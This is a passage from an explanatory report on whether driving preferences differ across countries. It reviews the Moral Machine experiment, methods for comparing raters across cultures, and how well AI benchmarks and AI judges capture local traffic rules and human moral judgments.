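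Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine worldwide effects.

| Preference | AMCE |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
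| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

The AMCE mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, so a value of 0.49 doesn't show that three quarters of people favor the young. Suppose 40 of 100 users always spare the young. The other 60 lean slightly toward the old but mostly decide on other grounds, so they spare the young 45 percent of the time. The young then survive in 67 percent of dilemmas, for an AMCE of 0.34, even though most users lean toward the old. The same could happen with driving ratings if a minority had very firm views about merging.

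A government might also reject a rule based on a strong preference. Awad and colleagues compare their results with the rules that a German ethics commission on automated driving published in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as users did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age. It therefore conflicts with users' preference for sparing the young, which was the third-largest effect in the Moral Machine.

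### Sorting countries into three clusters

To compare countries, the researchers calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then standardized each effect by subtracting its average over all the countries and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the effect varies between countries. A standardized score of −1 for sparing the young means that the effect in that country is one standard deviation below the average.

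Each country has nine scores, which can be treated as its position in a nine-dimensional space. The distance between two countries is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

The researchers grouped the countries with Ward's method. It starts with every country in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. If the groups contain n_A and n_B countries and their centers are a distance d apart, merging them adds

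n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B) × d²

Repeating this produces a tree that places similar countries close together and has three large branches, or clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

Ward's method will build a tree from any data, even if the countries don't form natural groups. But these clusters resemble an existing map of cultural values, and they reappeared among people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions. Chance or bad translation is therefore an unlikely explanation.

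The clusters are still a poor guide to driving. Japan and Pakistan are in the same cluster, though few people who have driven in both Tokyo and Karachi would say that the two cities share a driving culture. Standardizing also gives a country's attitude to pets the same weight as its attitude to jaywalkers, because all nine factors count equally no matter how much countries differ on them or how much they matter on the road.

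The preference for sparing the young and people of higher status was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. These two are among the few preferences tested that have an obvious counterpart in ordinary driving.

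### Differences in strength and differences in direction

A country can have a weaker preference for sparing the young than other countries do and still favor the young over the old. Krügel's (2024) dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes the clusters as differing mainly in the strength of some preferences. Suppose the average AMCE for age is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.05 (the second number is invented). A country with a standardized score of −1 would have an AMCE of 0.44, and its respondents would still spare the young 72 percent of the time.

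The Moral Machine website rescales the results so that the country with the weakest preference, out of 117, scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the rescaled scores for sparing more lives as 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's score means only that its preference for sparing more lives was the weakest of the 117. It doesn't show that Japanese users don't care how many people die.

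If countries share the same preferences and differ only in how strongly they hold them, one objective can satisfy the majority in every country on any question that involves a single factor. No objective could do this if most people in one country wanted to spare the young and most people in another wanted to spare the old.

Countries whose preferences differ only in strength can still give opposite answers when two factors conflict. Suppose people in two countries favor both the young and the law-abiding. The first country gives three points for being young and two for crossing legally, and the second reverses these values. If a car must hit either a young jaywalker or an older person crossing legally, the first country would spare the jaywalker and the second would spare the older person.

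Most choices about merging are of this kind. Pushing in risks a near miss, while holding back causes pointless waiting. Raters everywhere probably dislike both, but they can still disagree about which is worse.

A second study from the same website shows that countries can rank moral choices in the same order while disagreeing about what to do in each case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people about three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. On average across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley to a track where it kills one worker, 72 percent would divert it to a track where one worker's body stops it, and 51 percent would push a large man in front of it. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

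The level of approval varied considerably, though. Approval for pushing the man averaged 51 percent, so a majority presumably approved in some countries and disapproved in others. If driving judgments follow the same pattern, raters from two countries could agree on which of two merges is better but disagree about whether that merge is acceptable. Pairwise comparisons would then miss a disagreement that yes-or-no ratings would pick up.

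In the trolley study, Americans were among the Western participants most willing to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in the East. Comparing only the United States with China or Japan would therefore have exaggerated the difference between West and East. Most of the driving studies that compare two countries could have the same problem.

### Jaywalkers and the rule of law

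Awad and colleagues found that the more a country differs culturally from the United States, as measured by a separate survey of values, the more its Moral Machine answers tend to differ from American ones. Across 72 countries, the Spearman correlation between these two differences is 0.49, where 1 would mean that both rank the countries in the same order. Culture therefore helps to predict the answers but leaves much of the variation between countries unexplained.

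Users in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives. Users in collectivistic countries, which the researchers describe as emphasizing respect for older people, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Users in countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally.

The correlation most relevant to ordinary driving concerns jaywalkers. Users in richer countries and in countries with a stronger rule of law were harsher toward pedestrians who crossed illegally than users in poorer countries with weaker institutions. The researchers suggest this is probably because users in the poorer countries are used to seeing people break rules without punishment.

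Drivers almost never have to decide whether a child or a pensioner dies, but every day they meet people who break traffic rules, such as a pedestrian who steps out against the signal or a driver who forces their way in from a closed lane. Deciding whether to yield to such people raises the question of how much consideration they deserve. Yin and colleagues found that drivers in Wuhan who blamed pedestrians for crossing rudely or illegally were less willing to yield to them.

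All three clusters favored law-abiding pedestrians about equally, even though this preference varies with the strength of a country's institutions. Each cluster can contain countries with strong institutions and countries with weak ones, so their differences disappear in the average. A developer who collected one set of ratings per cluster could therefore miss the difference most relevant to driving.

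Arslan and Özkan's survey is consistent with this, since drivers in countries with poor governance reported more violations other than speeding. People there may both break more rules and excuse more rule-breaking. If that tolerance extends to cars, raters there would mark down an illegal merge less often. Waymo's rubric deducts two points for a legal fault, so if raters in one country applied that deduction ten percentage points less often, their average score would be 0.2 points higher.

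That last step is an inference and could be wrong. Someone may forgive a pedestrian who crosses illegally, mostly at his or her own risk, but not a driver who pushes in and endangers other people. What counts as an illegal crossing also differs between countries. As in Arslan and Özkan's survey, the effects of wealth and institutions are hard to separate.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine spread online, and anyone could take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is self-selected and may not match the population of each country. In the trolley study from the same website, the researchers estimated that a third of participants were young, college-educated men. Participants didn't need to be drivers. The website assigned them to a country by their IP address, so a Brazilian student in Berlin would have counted as German.

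Moral Machine users differ from the rest of their country by different amounts in different countries. For comparisons between countries, this may matter more than the usual worry that they differ at all. Where nearly everyone is online, visitors to an English or Spanish website about self-driving cars may be fairly ordinary. Where few people are online, the visitors are probably richer and better educated than their neighbors. Comparing one kind of country with the other would then partly mean comparing two social classes. If the users in poorer countries were unusually cosmopolitan, the experiment may have understated how much whole populations disagree.

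The researchers reweighted the data to correct for demographic differences and considered the result reassuring. They also argue that unreliable answers wouldn't match known cultural groupings and economic statistics so well. This is a good argument against pure noise but a weaker one against selection bias, because young, educated internet users also differ from country to country.

Some national samples were also small. A country like the United States could supply hundreds of thousands of users, but the smallest sample had 101. If each of those 101 people completed one session, they would have judged about 202 dilemmas about age, and the country's AMCE for age would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. An error that large could easily move a country from one side of the average to the other.

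Country averages also hide much individual disagreement. The young survived 74.5 percent of the time, so two randomly chosen decisions about age would go opposite ways 38 percent of the time. Part of this comes from differences between the dilemmas, since someone who usually spares the young may still spare three old people over one child. As with the photographs of junctions, national averages could differ with little effect on how often individuals disagree.

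Demographic groups don't explain this spread. About 493,000 users reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these divided users into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both favored saving women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

The circumstances in which people answer may matter more than who they are. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed Americans a similar dilemma with one pedestrian and one passenger. Participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 percent of the time when they had five seconds to answer and 36.5 percent of the time when they had 30 seconds. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group, which may have affected the comparison. Still, a gap of 15 percentage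 points is large, given that the preference between pedestrians and passengers is weak worldwide. Time pressure could also distort a comparison of driving raters.

### Letting people refuse to choose

The most serious criticism of the Moral Machine is that it did not let people choose to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine. The rest could also choose equal treatment.

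When forced to choose, 87.7 percent of participants saved women over men, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was an option. For age, 96.1 percent saved children when forced to choose, but only 22.2 percent did when equal treatment was available, according to the results that Paulo and colleagues report. The number of lives was the exception, since 60 percent still wanted to save more people when they could choose equal treatment.

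In a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey mentioned killing and the third did not. This could make treating children and elderly people equally sound more appealing, because the option didn't mention that someone would still die. Bigman and Gray had tried to address this in a second survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell but remained high for most features. Lawfulness was an exception, with a narrow majority, 53.1 percent, wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

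The reply also presented new data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could open a page with nine sliders and set how much weight each factor should have. Placing a slider in the middle meant treating both groups equally. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. For sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, the most common position was the middle. It was also the middle for social status, although the same users had favored people of higher status in their decisions.

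Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own decisions, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict what they had just done. That bias would make the preferences users kept look stronger than they are. It can't explain why users abandoned the preference for high status, so that result is more convincing.

Status was one of the factors on which the Eastern and Southern countries differed most, and the Southern cluster also had distinctive preferences about sex and fitness. When users could directly choose to ignore these three factors, most did. The reply combines users from every country, so those in the Southern cluster may have answered differently. Still, a good part of the reported disagreement between countries concerns preferences that many users would not want a car to act on.

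The third option, "treat equally", could mean flipping a coin, ignoring who the people are, or something else. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) replaced it with one of three explicit rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The 102 participants chose the impartial rule 76 percent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was to choose at random, and 61 percent when it was to alternate.

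| Third option | Chose it for age | Chose it for sex |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| An explicit impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The three samples differed, and the last was small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. But the answer about sex is stable, while the majority shifts from treating young and old equally to saving the young. Bigman and Gray were right that forced choices can create a preference, but the preference for the young is not merely an artifact, as the original researchers argued.

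Developers who force raters to choose between two trajectories could create an apparent cultural difference in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 raters in each of two countries don't care whether a car creeps forward or waits. In the first country, 14 of the other 20 prefer creeping and 6 prefer waiting, and in the second country the numbers are reversed. If the indifferent raters split evenly, creeping wins 54 to 46 in the first country and loses 46 to 54 in the second. If developers allowed ties, they would see that most raters in both countries have no preference.

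### From certain deaths to small risks

Some critics doubt that the dilemmas have any connection with traffic. Krügel summarizes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car with enough control to choose its victims would usually have enough control to avoid the crash. Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response, so a car should never weigh up victims.

Even if such crashes do happen, the Moral Machine also differs from real driving because its users knew exactly who would die, while drivers deal with small chances of harm. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, show why people's choices when deaths are certain don't determine their choices when deaths are only possible. Someone who would always let one person die to save two might have to choose between a one-half chance that one person dies and a one-third chance that two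 people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 compared with 0.67), but the second has a lower chance that anybody dies. Two people who gave identical answers on the Moral Machine could reasonably choose differently here.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but their choices depended on how likely each side was to be injured.

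Ordinary driving still involves moral choices. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room moves closer to the vehicle on its other side. A car that follows closely puts the people ahead at risk without benefiting them. Krügel and Uhl point to patents from Google and Waymo that describe a car multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A patent doesn't show that any car on the road works this way, but engineers have to give a car some way of handling these trade-offs, whether or not they think of it as ethics.

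A car merging from a ramp may push in if its software counts only the risk to the car itself, but wait if the software also counts the risk to others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pushing in has a risk of 2 for the merging car and 3 for the driver behind, and waiting has risks of 3 and 1. Pushing in is safer for the merging car, but waiting has the lower total risk, 4 instead of 5. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared motion-planning software based on these two perspectives and found that a car could greatly reduce the risk to others by taking slightly more risk itself.

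Krügel and Uhl studied how people want such risks distributed. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right through 99 positions. The middle position had the lowest total chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. When each neighboring car held one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one side had more people, participants moved the car away from that side by about two positions for each extra person. They accepted a slightly higher total chance of a collision to make the deadliest collision less likely.

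The participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. In dilemmas where somebody is certain to die, people tend to want a car that protects them as its passengers, but that tendency did not appear here. A developer who inferred everyday preferences from fatal dilemmas would therefore have been wrong about this preference.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and found very similar preferences about distributing risk. In every country, the vast majority weighed both the probability and the severity of an accident, and people gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability justified. The researchers concluded that countries would agree more easily on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashing.

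This is better evidence about driving than the Moral Machine, and it points toward agreement. It is consistent with the hazard tests, in which British drivers reported danger sooner than Malaysian drivers, because people can agree on how to share a known risk and still disagree about how risky a short gap is. The German participants didn't have to judge the risk themselves, since they saw bars showing how likely each collision was.

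### Merging, yielding and following distance

The Moral Machine suggests one plausible reason why countries might disagree about yielding, which is that tolerance of people who break traffic rules varies with a country's institutions. But sparing a jaywalker in the dilemmas meant killing somebody else, while on an ordinary street it means braking and losing a few seconds. Someone who would sacrifice the jaywalker in a dilemma would surely want the car to stop there. Raters may instead disagree about whether the car should slow down early to invite the pedestrian across or keep its speed until the pedestrian steps out.

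The eight-country study is more useful for following distance and lane position, since these choices largely concern how much risk each road user bears. If people everywhere want a similar balance of risk between road users, a developer may not need separate preferences for each country. However, the same following distance can still be more dangerous where drivers brake harder or cut in more often.

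Merging involves time and courtesy as well as risk. The Moral Machine's strongest preferences help little here, because a car on a ramp usually can't tell the age of the driver behind it and shouldn't factor in that driver's salary. Users of the website never had to decide whether saving half a minute justifies making another driver brake, or whether drivers in the main lane should make room.

German law doesn't settle this either. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), German rules require that automated vehicles harm neither the safety nor the flow of traffic. A car may fail the safety requirement by pushing in or the flow requirement by waiting, so somebody still has to decide how much delay to accept for a safer merge.

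## How should raters from different driving cultures be compared?

Suppose Malaysian raters prefer the car that pushes in at the end of the ramp and German raters prefer the car that waits. The two groups may have different norms, but they may also have watched different roads, assumed different laws or used the rating scale differently, or one group may have been unusual by chance. Researchers can easily rule out most of these explanations if they plan for them before collecting the ratings, but it is very hard to do so afterward.

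### Two groups of raters, two sets of roads

The most important step is to film merges in both countries and show all the clips to both groups, as Lim and colleagues did with clips of hazards. The table shows invented figures for the share of raters who prefer pushing in over waiting.

| | Merges in Malaysia | Merges in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian raters | 80% | 70% |
| German raters | 65% | 55% |

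Both groups favor pushing in 10 percentage points more often on the Malaysian roads, perhaps because the ramps there are shorter. Malaysian raters favor it 15 points more often than German raters do on either country's roads. If each group had seen only its home roads, the researchers would have compared 80 percent with 55 percent and might have attributed the whole 25-point gap to differences between the raters.

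The groups might also agree about German merges and disagree only about Malaysian ones. That would suggest a difference in local knowledge rather than in general taste. Malaysian raters may know, for example, that the driver behind will probably make room.

Malaysians drive on the left and Germans on the right, so each group would see traffic on the unfamiliar side in half of the clips. Researchers can mirror those clips, but they then have to restore the lettering on signs and number plates, which is easier in a simulator than in real video. They should also show some raters both the original and mirrored versions of a clip from their own country, to check that mirroring alone does not change their ratings.

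Each clip needs a short statement of the law, such as the speed limit and who has priority. Otherwise raters will probably apply the law they know, and a disagreement about merging may only be a disagreement about who had to yield.

Raters also need to know whose customs to apply. A German rating a merge in Kuala Lumpur could judge it by German customs or by local ones. Both approaches are sensible, so researchers could randomly assign each rater to use home or local customs. If the two groups of raters disagree only when they judge by home customs, they have different standards but similar ideas about what suits the road in the clip. If they still disagree when both judge by local customs, at least one group may be wrong about those customs.

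Researchers should also have the instructions translated and then translated back into the original language, as Ventsislavova and colleagues did for their hazard tests. This would catch a mistranslation of "assertive" as "aggressive", but it can miss a word that has the right dictionary meaning but sounds harsher in one language, so a few pilot interviews are worthwhile too.

Finally, the groups should be similar in age, sex and driving experience, and should come from several cities in each country. With one city per country, nobody could tell a national difference from a difference between two cities.

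### Marks, choices and response styles

People in different countries may use a rating scale differently even when they hold the same opinion. These habits are called response styles. *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists eight of them, including a tendency to agree with any proposed statement (acquiescence), a preference for the ends of the scale (extreme responding) and a preference for the middle. Response styles can change a group's average rating, the spread of its ratings or both.

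Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, calls response bias a serious threat to comparisons between countries. This bias can come from education as well as nationality. People who had been taught more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behavior, probably because they were more confident. Professional raters could similarly use more of the scale than members of the public, so a company that compared trained raters in one country with untrained raters in another might mistake an effect of training for a cultural difference.

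Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem, because a rater who never gives more than an 8 can still say which of two merges is better. *Response Styles and Personality Traits* describes a personality questionnaire that makes people choose between options for this reason. But changing the format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, compared two ways of answering and found that each produced its own response styles.

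Pairwise choices also can't show whether either merge was acceptable. It is therefore best to collect both marks and pairwise choices, let raters call a pair equal, and correct the marks for response style.

Researchers can use anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. These are short descriptions that everyone rates in addition to the items of interest. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings give an estimate of how they use the scale. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used 30 vignettes about hypothetical people. The samples differed clearly in how often they chose extreme and neutral answers, and correcting for this changed the ranking of countries by how conscientious people said they were.

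For driving, the vignettes could be short clips. Suppose two groups rate a clearly bad drive, a clearly good drive and the merge being studied (all numbers are invented).

| | Bad drive | Good drive | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Group B | 4 | 8 | 7 |

A simple correction expresses the merge as a position between the two anchors:

corrected mark = (merge − bad drive) / (good drive − bad drive)

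Group A's corrected mark is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75, and group B's is (7 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.75. The groups hold the same opinion of the merge, and the one-point gap came from how they use the scale. Identical marks can also hide a disagreement. If both groups had given the merge a 7, group A's corrected mark would have been 0.63 and group B's 0.75.

Using anchors to compare raters works only if both groups have the same opinion of the anchor drives. A forced merge would be a bad anchor because the correction would remove the difference researchers are looking for. A drive in which the car runs a red light and hits a parked van is a much safer choice. A few anchors at the extremes can't show how people use the middle of the scale, so researchers also need some moderately bad drives that don't involve gaps or yielding.

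### Separating culture from opinion and noise

Once the marks are comparable, researchers can split their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts. Each mark is treated as a sum:

mark = overall average + scene + group + (group × scene) + rater + (rater × scene) + noise

The scene term measures how good a drive looks to raters overall. The group term measures how generously a group marks everything, and the rater term measures the same for an individual. The "group × scene" term measures a group's opinion specific to a scene, such as a liking for forced merges but not tailgating. This term is the best evidence of a cultural difference in what counts as good driving, because a group's generosity raises all its marks without changing how it ranks the maneuvers.

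To estimate the noise, researchers show each rater some clips twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first answer. If the noise has the same variance each time, the average squared difference between the two marks is twice that variance, so an average squared difference of 1.0 means a noise variance of 0.5. Without repeated clips, researchers can't distinguish a rater's firm but unusual opinion of one scene from an accidental click.

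| Part | Variance (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 2.0 | 50% |
| Group | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Group × scene | 0.2 | 5% |
| Rater | 0.6 | 15% |
| Rater × scene | 0.6 | 15% |
| Noise | 0.5 | 12.5% |

In this example, individuals differ far more than groups do, as they did in the six-country survey of driving habits. But 5 percent isn't negligible, because a group × scene variance of 0.2 would typically put the two groups' opinions of a scene about 0.6 points apart, on top of any difference in how generously they rate overall.

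Repeated pairs serve the same purpose for pairwise choices. If a rater slips with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Raters who change their answer on 18 percent of repeated pairs are therefore slipping about 10 percent of the time. Slips move every result toward an even split, so true support of 80 and 65 percent would show up as 74 and 62 percent. This noise hides cultural differences and doesn't create them unless one group slips more often than the other.

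### How many raters?

Researchers usually want at most a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does (the power). If a share p1 of one population and p2 of the other prefer pushing in, the number of raters needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

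The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. For 80 and 65 percent support, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275)/0.0225, or about 135.

| Support in each population | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 65% | 135 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 27% | 10 |

The comparison of Lima and New York had ten raters per group, enough to reliably detect only a gap of roughly 50 points or more. With a gap that large, most people in one country would prefer the maneuver that most people in the other rejected. The differences in the hazard and junction experiments were much smaller.

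Even 135 raters per group may be too few. If raters make mistakes 10 percent of the time, researchers have to distinguish 74 percent from 62 percent, which takes about 233 raters per group. Testing 40 merges would also produce about two false alarms if there were no real differences. Dividing the 5 percent significance threshold by 40 prevents this but raises the requirement from 135 raters per group to about 285.

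It is tempting to hire ten people and show each of them hundreds of clips. This doesn't help at all with a single maneuver, because each person still has only one opinion of it. It helps a little with a broader question, such as how often Malaysians prefer the more assertive of two merges, but answers from the same person tend to go together. If k is the number of clips per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's answers, then n raters are worth about

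n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters who judge 40 clips each give 400 answers that are worth about 45. However many clips they watch, the total can never exceed 10/0.2 = 50. Those ten people may include two very impatient drivers, and a thousand more clips would only measure their impatience more precisely.

Researchers also need many clips to generalize about merging, just as they need many raters to generalize about a population. A study with 135 raters per group and one merge shows only what people think of that merge, which may have an odd ramp or an unusually slow truck. An efficient study would give each of several hundred raters a different small selection from a large pool of clips.

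### Do AI models know the local rules?

Recruiting several hundred drivers in every market is expensive, so developers have reason to use an AI model to rate the driving instead. The model would at least need information on how local rules differ.

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests models with 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions cover what is in the scene, what will happen next, what the car should do and what the local rules are. The models have to work out the country from clues such as signs and number plates. To make sure that location mattered, the researchers kept each scene fixed, substituted other countries' rules and used the results to filter the questions. This check and basic quality control reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800, and a further review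 reduced those to the final 5,053.

The scores of seven open models that can read images varied widely between countries. The table shows two models' accuracy on questions about what is in the scene and on all questions.

| Model | US scenes | Japanese scenes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given the relevant rule | 90.4% | 82.4% | 70.3% |
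| InternVL3-8B | 93.4% | 17.6% | 61.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, given the relevant rule | 94.9% | 95.8% | 77.2% |

The models could often detect the important detail, such as an inverted triangular sign in Japan, but did not connect it with the local rule, which in this case is to stop. Supplying the rule fixed many such errors, while supplying the wrong rule made the models less accurate. Ma and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B to give the answers it would have given when supplied with the rule. It then scored 77.3 percent without the rule, but the training covered the same six countries, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in others.

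The models tested were small and none were proprietary, so the best current models may do much better. A more lasting problem is that every question has one right answer, based on a traffic rule. A model could answer them all correctly and still fail to predict whether drivers in Osaka think a merging car should wait.

InternVL3-8B also answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly without seeing the image. The researchers attribute such results partly to the models' tendency to choose cautious actions, such as slowing or yielding, which are often correct. A judge with this tendency might rate the car that waits at a ramp higher in every country.

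One of the benchmark's examples also shows why mirroring matters. Ma and colleagues contrast China and the United States, where drivers may often turn right on a red light, with Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, where they generally may not. But traffic in the last three countries keeps to the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the equivalent maneuver would be a left turn.

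### Can AI models judge driving quality?

DriveJudge, a system that Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, judges driving quality. An AI model selects which of seven standard measures, such as lane keeping and progress, are relevant to the scene, and ordinary software calculates the score from those measures. For example, the model can switch off the penalty for leaving the lane if the car has to move around a stopped truck.

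The larger version of DriveJudge chose the same trajectory as the human label in 82.8 percent of 862 test pairs. DriveCritic, the earlier AI judge from Song and colleagues, did so in 76.3 percent. General-purpose models without special training did little better than guessing, and GPT-5 matched the human label in 55.2 percent.

Sun and colleagues dropped another 304 pairs as ambiguous, such as choices between creeping forward and staying still, so the 862 pairs don't include them. On the full set, DriveJudge's accuracy could be anywhere from 61 percent, if it disagreed with every removed label, to 87 percent, if it agreed with all of them. Its published score is therefore little evidence of how well it judges choices like the one on the ramp.

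The removed labels may not have been arbitrary. DriveCritic scored 76.0 percent on all 1,166 pairs and 76.3 percent on the 862 that were kept. If both figures describe the same model, it matched about 75 percent of the removed labels, well above the 50 percent expected from random choices, so the annotator may have had a consistent preference that the model learned. This inference is shaky because the same calculation for the older rule-based score gives an impossible result, which means the scoring of at least one method must differ between the two papers.

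Both judges learned from a narrow source. DriveJudge's model works from instructions that all signs and markings follow US rules and that vehicles drive on the right. GPT-5 labeled many of DriveCritic's training pairs, using instructions distilled from the guidelines of the one author who had labeled the test pairs. With those instructions, GPT-5 matched 82 percent of the author's labels. This suggests a sensible use for AI judges, in which local raters settle the guidelines and a model applies them to thousands of scenes. The model would be extending the local raters' judgment, so somebody would still have to collect it.

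AI judges also need a test for noise. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories, DriveCritic changed its choice in 18 percent of pairs. Querying the same model a thousand times would not fix its biases, much as having ten raters score a thousand clips would not make them represent a whole population.

### What models answer to Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine can test whether models reproduce differences between countries, because researchers already know how people in each country answered its dilemmas. Failing this test would be a reason to doubt that a model could replace local driving raters, but passing would not prove that it could, because the dilemmas are a poor guide to how people judge merging.

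Many models share people's general preferences but exaggerate them. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models. GPT-4's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer had an average marginal component effect (AMCE) above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to human answers. Increasing a model's size helps more. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21 percent. However, that distance is measured from the worldwide average, so a model could reduce it without learning anything about particular countries.

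In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) put dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages and compared the answers with those of people in the countries where each language is spoken. They measured the distance across six preferences, on a scale from 0 to about 2.45, and only three models scored below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest away, mainly because it gave nearly the same answer every time. If 75 percent of people would spare the younger group, a model that always spares it agrees with the majority but is 25 points too high, while a model that chooses at random is 25 points too low. A good stand-in for local raters has to match the share of raters who choose each option, not just the majority choice.

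A model told to respond as a Malaysian driver might exaggerate how Malaysian drivers differ from others, so developers may not get reliable local answers this way. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* gave three models roles that included Western and Eastern nationalities, political views and ages. The roles generally changed the models' answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas more than the same traits change people's. Political views had an especially large effect on GPT-4o, although conservative and progressive people answer the dilemmas much alike.

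The most direct test of national knowledge is *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with people in 20 countries. Adding a paragraph about a country's values reduced one model's distance from that country's answers only slightly, from 0.454 to 0.452. The paper's own method reduced it to 0.346 by combining the answers of four simulated people, based on survey data from the country, with a running average of earlier answers.

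Most of that improvement evidently did not depend on knowing which country was involved. Giving two other models the wrong country's profile, either a random one or a very different one, increased the distance by only 0.001 to 0.003 for the smaller model and about 0.02 for the larger. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that their measure gives better scores to less extreme answers, so a model can improve just by becoming less certain.

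Developers could run the same check on driving. They would collect choices from a few hundred raters in Malaysia and Germany, hide those choices from the model, and ask it to predict how each group split on each merge. Then they would compare the predictions for each country with the other country's raters. If the predictions for Malaysia fitted the German raters just as well as the Malaysian ones, the model would have learned only what drivers in general prefer. If they fitted the German raters much worse, the model might be able to replace some raters for similar scenes in those two countries.

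## What happens when disagreeing raters are merged into one objective?

A developer with ratings from several countries may combine them into one dataset and train a single reward model on it. What the car learns then depends partly on how many raters came from each country.

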